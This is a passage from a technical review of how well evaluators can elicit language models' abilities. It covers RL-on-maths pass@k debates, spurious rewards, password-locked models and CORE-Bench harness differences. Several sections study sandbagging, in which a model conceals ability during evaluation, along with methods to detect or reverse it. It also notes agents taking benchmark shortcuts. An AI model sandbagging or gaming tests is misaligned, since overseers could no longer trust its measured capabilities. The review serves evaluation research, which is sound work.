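Equal practice could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models benchmarks as a game between developers who can train for the test. Under current rules the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing its own choice. The paper proves that if the evaluator tunes every model before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks models by their underlying quality. Intuitively, a developer gains little from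 extra practice if every model will get the same practice anyway.

Giving every model the same practice only works if evaluators can fine-tune the models, and some commercial developers make that difficult. Zhang and colleagues reply that those developers are at fault, and that using such tests would give them a reason to allow fine-tuning.

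## Mathematics scores before and after reinforcement learning

Wang and Heckel's results left open whether reinforcement learning on maths problems gives the base model a new ability or only makes an existing one easier to elicit. Since 2025, researchers have debated this mostly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards the correct ones.

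A score from one attempt per problem can't show whether reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve new problems or made it more likely to solve problems it could already solve. If a base model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 50 and the trained model solves it in 40 out of 50, the expected score on that problem rises from 2% to 80%, although the base model could already write a correct solution.

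### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore compared models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they drew $n \ge k$ samples, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

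then averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ of the $n$ samples, picked at random, are all wrong. With 2 correct samples out of 10 and $k = 3$, the estimate is $1 - 56/120 = 0.53$. Putting the success rate of 0.2 straight into $1-(1-p)^3$ gives 0.49, and that shortcut is too low on average.

Suppose a test has two problems and each model gets ten attempts at both. The base model solves each problem twice. After training, it solves the first problem nine times and the second never:

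| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 38% | 53% | 78% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training more than doubles the score for one attempt, but from three attempts onward the base model is ahead.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5 and LLaMA models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on six maths benchmarks. The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, and the base models caught up when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, an American school competition, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably and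 does not give it new ones.

Their more detailed results are less uniform. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a common algorithm that judges each solution against the others for the same problem, and tested it on new problems from Omni-MATH, the source of its training problems, and on MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
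| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The base model does not always overtake the trained model. After 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead on MATH500 at $k = 256$, and models trained with three of the five other algorithms were slightly ahead on Omni-MATH. The drop in score at $k = 256$ came mostly from the later training steps, which raised the score at $k = 1$ only a little.

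The crossing point also depends on the set-up. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for about 20 passes through its training problems. On MATH500, the trained model scored higher than the base model at $k = 4$ and lower at $k = 8$. On the harder AIME 2025, the two models were level at $k = 16$.

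### Lucky answers and unsound reasoning

Checking only the final answer gives credit for lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

To see how much guessing mattered, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model answered correctly in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model wrote at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the trained model to 23. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes answered without any reasoning. The base model then had sound solutions to 5 of 6 hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to 4 of 6. Guessing therefore can't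 explain the GSM8K result, though the AIME check is too small to show much. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their released post-trained versions on tasks where luck should help even less, because the model has to call tools or shop online over many steps. On the shopping benchmark, the base version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights completed 88% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and the post-trained version completed 56%. The post-trained version succeeded every time on 26% of the tasks, while the base version did so on none.

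These comparisons cover a developer's whole post-training recipe, which usually isn't public, and the base and post-trained models ran under different conditions. The base models used a simple harness that accepted loosely written tool calls, which raised their average pass@32 on one benchmark from 15% to 49%. Oh and colleagues didn't use the harness for the post-trained models because it lowered their scores, and they switched off those models' extended reasoning where they could.

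### Problems that only the trained model solves

A model may have learned to solve new problems during training even if its pass@256 falls. For a problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. As Chen and colleagues point out, a problem that the model solves in 1 of 8 training attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, so that the model fails on other problems it used to solve. These losses may outweigh gains on a few new problems and lower the overall pass@256.

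Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that their base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more of the other problems stopped being solvable. However, a model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If it solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

They also trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training could only discourage wrong answers, because there were no correct ones to reward. The result could mean that the model gained new solutions, or that rare solutions it could already write became more likely. The method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the gain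 was at most 0.4 points.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the choice between new and old ability is partly false, because small chances of error compound over a long solution. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. It will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail in all of 256 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, about 8% of attempts succeed. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

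Results from late 2026 are still mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested a small OLMo 2 model on GSM8K throughout training. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, partly because probes for reasoning mistakes did no better on later versions of it. The initial 94.5% supports that conclusion for most of the problems, but the rise to 96.9% doesn't. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning lets a model solve essentially no problems that the base model couldn't. It reports that pass@64 for Qwen3-14B fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which would be a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

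Pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it stayed well above its base model at every $k$. Reinforcement learning has no such outside source of solutions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which the success of reinforcement learning depended on whether the base model already gave the desired behaviour enough probability. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the emerging view is that the effect depends on difficulty, so that training sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what it can do.

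### Rewards that ignore the right answer

If training mainly brings out existing ability, the reward may not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. These are the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, where it started at 49.4%:

| The program rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
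| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, at random | 21.4 |
| Any response with an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. This effect rarely carried over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models' scores mostly stayed level or fell when rewards were unrelated to correctness, while rewarding correct answers clearly improved the OLMo models' scores.

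Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to the Python code that the Qwen maths models often write as they reason, though they can't run it. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were spurious. If every response had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, the score would still have risen by only 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

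Random rewards can favour a habit because GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 108%. The limit therefore restrains only the random penalties, and over many updates a likely token becomes even more likely. Shao and colleagues call this clipping bias, and they warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in capability.

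Chen and colleagues measured the same base model on the same benchmark at 64.5%, 15 points above the starting score, when they accepted a correct answer in any box in the response. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from learning where to put the answer. Subtracting the 15 points from the 21.4-point gain would be wrong, because lenient marking would also help the trained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object more generally that papers on reinforcement learning often use weak starting scores. They argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the base model when the base model has a few solved examples in its prompt.

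### Leaked problems, or something about the model

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: Qwen2.5-Math had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic, correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a test written after the models' training data ended, also fit this explanation. The weaker rewards changed the score on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

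Leaks can't explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) gives a theoretical account of how spurious rewards can help even without contamination. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, then produced such gains on synthetic arithmetic problems. They used OLMo 2, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, and trained several of these with either correct or random rewards:

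| OLMo 2 snapshot | Before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Shortly after, with curated data | 13.5% | – | 26.8 |

Mao and colleagues prove formally that the random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. They treat the response to such training as a probe that cannot learn the task from its labels, and so avoids the problem that Hewitt and Liang exposed with random tags. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best run's score still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

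The effect is erratic. The 26.8-point average comes from four of the eight runs, and only three of twelve snapshots from the later training stage gained more than 10 points on average. Picking the best run requires the correct answers, so 68.5% overstates what a developer could get without them. The later training stage also used selected, task-focused data, which may have supplied much of what the random rewards brought out.

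In October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* still considered the cause unresolved because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. On the broader dispute, there is good evidence that modest runs of reinforcement learning on models with up to about 35 billion weights mostly make them more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. The evidence is much weaker on whether longer training or larger models would give the same result. Nobody knows what these base models could do, whereas experimenters would know if they had hidden the ability themselves.

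### Instruction tuning compared with solved examples

The same question arises for instruction tuning. Base models often fail a task when given only the question, but solved examples in the prompt can show them what to do. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested whether instruction-tuned models do well on the same tasks that their base models do well on when given examples. They instruction-tuned 90 models, built from LLaMA 2 and Mistral, on up to 37 tasks, and tested them on those and other tasks.

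Scores across tasks were significantly correlated, and the base model without examples performed close to chance. To separate understanding an instruction from solving the task, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained models to write their own examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. They conclude that pretraining data limits both kinds of model in the same way, although the choice of instruction data also matters.

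The correlation only weakly supports a common limit, because some tasks are harder than others for almost any model, and that alone would make the scores correlate. The correlation would be just as strong if instruction tuning added 20 points to every task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues avoid comparing the scores directly, because the tuned models had seen far more examples. But only a direct comparison with matched examples could show how much tuning adds.

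### Measuring the missing part in bytes

These disputes are about the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style or format to use. Some supporters point out that 1,000 training examples can be enough, others that changing few weights can be, and others that a good prompt can be. Critics reply that scores often keep rising with more data. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) compare these arguments on one scale by asking how much information someone has to add to the model to reach a given score.

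For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define task complexity as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use the model. The program must contain everything else it needs, such as prompts, training data or new weights. Standard Python libraries are free.

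No algorithm can compute this minimum in general, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. The first contains a prompt with examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. The second contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers. The third contains the finished weights of an adapter. They compressed the text in the first two kinds with the model's own predictions, so that likely tokens take few bits, as in Voita and Titov's codes. Then they kept the programs that no other program beat on both length and score. The shortest of these mostly contained prompts, the medium-length ones mostly contained training examples, and the longest always contained weights.

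Very short programs raised scores substantially. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, whereas none of the three pretrained models had scored above 29.6% with an empty prompt. A program of roughly 150 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long, brought the score to 78.4%. For the 7-billion-weight version, 499 bytes raised the standard score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4.

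Getting the best score out of a pretrained model took much more. IFEval, in this table, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check:

| Model and test | Best score from pretrained model | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | about 625 kilobytes |
| OLMo 3 7B, IFEval | 68.5% | about 3 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 58.4% | about 6.2 gigabytes |

After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes barely changed any of these scores. The best scores also rose, reaching 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. OLMo 3 7B with random weights never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K with any program.

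This measures how much information a model needs to reach each score, instead of giving a yes or no answer to whether it already had the ability. With half a kilobyte, the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 could reach about 72% on the grade-school maths test, but the next six points took far more. A rule that calls an ability latent if a prompt can elicit it and absent if it takes training would need a cutoff somewhere on that curve. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set one because they see no principled place for it. For the smaller OLMo 3, the curve also shows that post-training put into the weights most of the several hundred kilobytes that a user would otherwise have had to supply.

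Some of that information was practice for the tests, because the post-training data of both models included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran two more tasks to check for this. The program lengths are upper bounds, and the gigabyte figure is a loose one. SmolLM3's 3 billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the longest program probably contains a complete retrained copy of the model. A program of that size could instead contain the post-trained weights and score 82.8%.

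The measure counts information and ignores computing time, so a short program doesn't prove that the model could already do the task. For example, the rules of Go and a learning algorithm fit into a small program, but running it for long enough can turn a network with random weights into a player stronger than any human. Reinforcement learning on maths problems is similar, because the model writes its own solutions and the program has to supply only the questions and answers.

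## Models with an ability hidden on purpose

If an elicitation method raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, the evaluator still doesn't know how well the method worked. The model's limit could be 55%, or it could be 90%. To check a method, researchers need a model whose ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password.

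Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as present if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking for a professional translation from French is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary is not. The password is a reasonable prompt because it contains no help with the task, so the score with the password is a known target. A method's recovery is

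$$R = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{locked}}}{a_{\text{password}} - a_{\text{locked}}},$$

where $a_{\text{locked}}$ is accuracy without the password, $a_{\text{password}}$ is accuracy with it, and $a_{\text{after}}$ is accuracy after elicitation, again without the password. A model that scores 10% locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation has a recovery of 80%.

### One demonstration or several hundred

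The main experiments used four tasks and pretrained models with about 7 billion weights. The weaker models they imitated came from the Pythia family. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on correct demonstrations, passing over the same few examples many times:

| Task | Problems | Demonstrations that recovered most of the hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Often one |
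| Competition maths (MATH) | 12,500 | Often one |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | A few, but recovery stayed incomplete |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred |

They suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because each one is a single letter, which carries less information than a written solution and is easier to memorise.

On explaining mistakes, recovery fell short because of the demonstrations. It was almost complete when they came from the strong model that the locked model imitates when it sees the password. Poor demonstrations also limited recovery on other tasks. After training on answers from the weaker LLaMA 7B, the locked models did better than LLaMA itself but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations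 from an earlier Claude before evaluating it for dangerous capabilities, which could have caused the evaluation to underestimate those capabilities in the same way.

Training on part of a task often restored performance on the rest. Models trained on 512 demonstrations from one group of maths topics, or from one difficulty level, also recovered on the other maths problems. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent. When a model was locked on both programming and maths, training on demonstrations of either one also restored the other. This worked even when each domain had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

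An evaluator can't assume that fine-tuning on one task will bring out hidden ability on another. The later paper *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied how to detect sandbagging, which means concealing ability during an evaluation. One of its models underperformed on many tasks, and a demonstration of almost any of them improved its performance on the others. Another underperformed only on a set of computer-security exercises, and training it on other tasks barely improved its performance on those exercises.

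### Rewards without demonstrations

Good demonstrations may not exist, especially if a model is better at a task than the people testing it. So Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning that need only a way to grade answers. In expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems per round and then trained on the 64 best attempts, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and explaining mistakes.

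Reinforcement learning worked much less well on maths when the locked model imitated a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, because that model rarely solved anything. A round produces about six correct solutions to learn from if 1 attempt in 100 is correct, but all 32,000 attempts will probably produce none if only 1 in 100,000 is. A few demonstrations from a moderately capable model often fixed this by giving reinforcement learning a better starting point.

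### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) used locked models to compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which added a vector to the model's hidden states. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) write in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that, in that comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden ability but steering failed, and that only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

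Le and colleagues tried a different kind. They took the average difference $v$ between hidden states with and without the password, scaled it to length 1, and replaced each hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v.$$

This sets the hidden state's position along $v$ to $t$, its average value when the password is present. With $t = 0$ it deletes the direction, as Elazar and colleagues did to remove grammar from BERT. These are the recoveries on science questions, in percent:

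| Method | Range over 11 models | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the position to $t$ | 94 to 101 | 98 | 94 |
| Fine-tune | 90 to 103 | 102 | 100 |
| Delete the direction | 6 to 101 | 34 | 6 |
| Add noise to the weights | 0 to 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit a random direction | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lock releases only past a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position along the direction was about −28 without the password and 68 with it, and accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly 31. Deleting the direction moves the position only to 0, which explains why deletion often fails to release the lock.

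On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, setting the position recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B and 44% for Gemma-2-9B. On code, it recovered 92% to 105% for three models specialised in programming, but 39% for a general model. This is good evidence that steering can work, but Le and colleagues took $t$ from runs with the password, which an evaluator wouldn't have. A version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28%. Fine-tuning needs correct answers but no password, so it remains more practical for an unfamiliar model.

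Fine-tuning doesn't always work better than prompting. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested the same two locked Mistral models. Five solved examples in the prompt gave accuracies of 58% and 51%, while fine-tuning all the weights gave 28% and 18%, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs for the first model. The paper's main fine-tuning experiments used four demonstrations. If this one did too, the poor results fit Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice tasks need a few hundred.

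### An ability that every tested method missed

Hofstätter and colleagues also introduced a harder lock, and Le and colleagues built their own version of it. Setting the position made the score slightly worse (−11% recovered), and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The model still had the ability, since it scored within 4 points of its original accuracy when given the password. An evaluator without the password could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability. A failed elicitation is stronger evidence that an ability is missing if the same methods have worked on locks at least as difficult.

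The measured recovery also depended on the scoring rule here. On a released model with the harder lock, setting the position seemed to recover 89% when Le and colleagues read off the most probable answer letter. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

### What a few examples could have taught

When a few examples restore a high score, the model probably already had the ability, because so few examples could hardly have taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues' set-up includes a rough check of this. They had fine-tuned the weak models on the strong models' answers to a tenth of the problems, about 380 programs or 1,250 maths solutions, so that the weak models would attempt the tasks properly. The weak models stayed weak, while the locked models often recovered after one demonstration. The comparison isn't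 exact, since on most tasks the weak model was also much smaller.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why one example can be enough. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". If it can already produce all three, one example shows which kind of reply the task requires. A model that can't add has much more to learn. They measure the amount learned with

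$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

The sum is the length of Voita and Titov's online code, applied here to fine-tuning, where $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model's weights just before it trains on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$. The last term is the number of bits needed to encode $n$ new answers with the finished model's weights, $\theta^*$. Training on random labels gives an expected EDL of zero, because the labels contain nothing that helps with new items. When fine-tuning elicits an existing ability, EDL per example should fall steadily as the number of examples grows. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, EDL per example may rise before it falls.

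Donoway and colleagues also report a test with a known answer, in which teaching a model a skill in advance reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trainable weights instead of the number of examples. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of a pretrained model's missing performance, and so few weights have little room to store a new skill.

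A model's score can rise quickly even when it had no hidden ability. The model may have learned only the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring just the part of the output that contains the answer. Some tasks are also easy to learn from one example. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, a single demonstration of tic-tac-toe raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, including those of models with nothing hidden. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

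The best control is a model that never had the ability and is given the same fine-tuning. If the suspect model gains 40 points and the control gains 35, the fine-tuning probably taught most of the ability. If the control gains only 2, the suspect model probably had the ability already. A good control should be similar to the suspect model in size and general skill, so it is hard to find one outside experiments like these.

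Taylor and colleagues' experiment shows how important it is to compare locked models with ordinary ones. One team prepared five models, some locked, and another team had to find the locked ones. A single demonstration of the tested task restored full performance in every locked model. But one of the ordinary models gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and a reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Even when it could fine-tune the models, the second team classified only two of the five correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train on the computer-security exercises where one of the locked models underperformed.

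The ordinary models may already have had abilities that the usual prompt didn't bring out, as many models do, so these gains don't prove that one example taught them something new. The same uncertainty applies to the locked model that the team missed. Fine-tuning on one security exercise raised its score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, a recovery of around 270%. A recovery above 100% can mean either that the training taught the model something or that the password left some ability unused, so the password score is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

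Slow learning during training is poor evidence that a model lacked the ability beforehand. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them to stop using some of its rules. At the grammar's lowest level, the fine-tuned networks took longer to relearn the rules than a network with random weights took to learn them, because training first had to undo the suppression.

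### Locked models and ordinary under-performance

Greenblatt and colleagues expect ordinary hidden abilities to be harder to elicit than the ones they hid. Before locking most of their models, they trained the strong versions specifically on the task, which may have kept good answers unusually easy to elicit. The weak models had also learned to imitate good answers, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point. They consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about models that underperform unintentionally. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning might adapt to resist elicitation, whereas a password-locked model does not.

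One worry is that fine-tuning adds only a superficial lock that more fine-tuning can easily remove. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks to apply sequences of simple functions, with half of the 32 functions hidden behind a password. Networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the hidden ability as networks locked later, but they did recover it. The result is reassuring, though the networks had only 18 million weights and the task was artificial.

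Le and colleagues found a more serious limit on generalising from locked models, which is that a steering direction can fail completely when the under-performance has a different cause. A direction taken from models told in the prompt to answer wrongly recovered about 0% of the lost performance in password-locked models. Changing the subject didn't have this effect, since a direction found using grade-school science questions also worked on questions about hazardous biology. Researchers don't yet know which kind of hidden ability ordinary under-performance resembles.

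*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) provides some evidence that learning speed also reflects prior knowledge when nobody has hidden that knowledge on purpose. It fine-tuned a model to match medical terms with their identifiers. The model stopped improving by the tenth pass through the data on terms for which it already had some latent knowledge, but kept improving on the others through the twentieth. That difference, a factor of about two, is much smaller than the difference between one demonstration and several hundred, and it would be hard to interpret without the other terms for comparison.

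## CORE-Bench under two agent harnesses

Evaluators of an ordinary model don't have a known score to aim for, as experimenters with a password-locked model do, so they may not notice that a test has missed an ability until somebody runs the same tasks in another harness. This happened in December 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, nearly doubled after a change of harness.

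*CORE-Bench* (2024) contains 270 tasks built from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets a paper's code, its data and a readme file. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results, such as which group of patients had the highest median on a heart measurement. The test set has 45 tasks at this level.

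The official scores appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two of its nine benchmarks had previously been used to test four or more of its models in the same harness, so published scores reflected differences between harnesses as well as between models. The team built the leaderboard to address this by running every model on a given benchmark in the same harness. For CORE-Bench they used CORE-Agent, whose prompts contain specific guidance on reproducing papers. It looked like a good choice because it beat their general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons.

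### From 42% to 78% to 95%

Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 45 tasks, or 42%, with the CORE-Agent harness. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, and the same model solved 35, or 78%. The maintainers checked the result and announced it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The run with Carlini's harness cost $87, compared with $169 for the CORE-Agent run.

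Carlini had also found marking errors. The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three were identical, the range was a single value, so the program rejected answers that differed only by rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The maintainers marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks as correct and dropped a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. This brought its score to 42 out of 44, or 95%.

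Of the rise, 36 points came with the new harness and 18 with the new marking. But the maintainers corrected the marking only for the Claude Code run, so its 95% is not comparable with CORE-Agent's 42%. If CORE-Agent had also lost credit for correct answers on all eight tasks, its corrected score would be 27 out of 44, or 61%. Assuming its run contained no other marking errors, the gap between the harnesses would then be 34 points, which is still very large.

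### A gain that depended on the model

The maintainers also compared the two harnesses on three other Claude models, using the original marking:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four models in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. It solved four fewer tasks in Claude Code, but this is weak evidence that CORE-Agent suited it better, because nearly every score on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard comes from a single run, and with reasoning set to high, Opus 4.1 never scored above 42% there in any harness. There is stronger evidence that the effect of changing the harness varied between models. The score changes for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 differ by 44 points, which is about three standard errors even if the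 errors in all four scores are independent.

The maintainers suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models but hinder stronger ones.

Their own follow-up complicates both. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, searched agents' logs for problems and found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that an agent could read from files supplied with the code. They repaired or removed these tasks, added ten new ones, and tested three models on the resulting 39:

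| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 95% | 85% |

The developers' harnesses are Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenCode is an open-source harness that works with many models. Opus 4.5's advantage in Claude Code over CORE-Agent shrank to three tasks, even though the model had a reasoning budget only in Claude Code. The tasks had changed, so it is hard to say why the advantage shrank. Opus 4.6, a newer model, solved every task in CORE-Agent, which is evidence that CORE-Agent does not lower strong models' scores in general.

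GPT-5.4 now had the large gap, scoring much higher in Codex than in CORE-Agent with the same reasoning setting. A close fit to Codex can't fully explain this, because GPT-5.4 also did well in OpenCode. In the logs, it read the answer off an image of a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of Codex runs. Reading a figure usually gave the right answer when the code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code.

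In CORE-Agent, the links to the data for one task pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 also found faulty links, but it replaced them and solved the task. The effect of this set-up fault on the score therefore depended on the model.

### Fine-tuning in one harness

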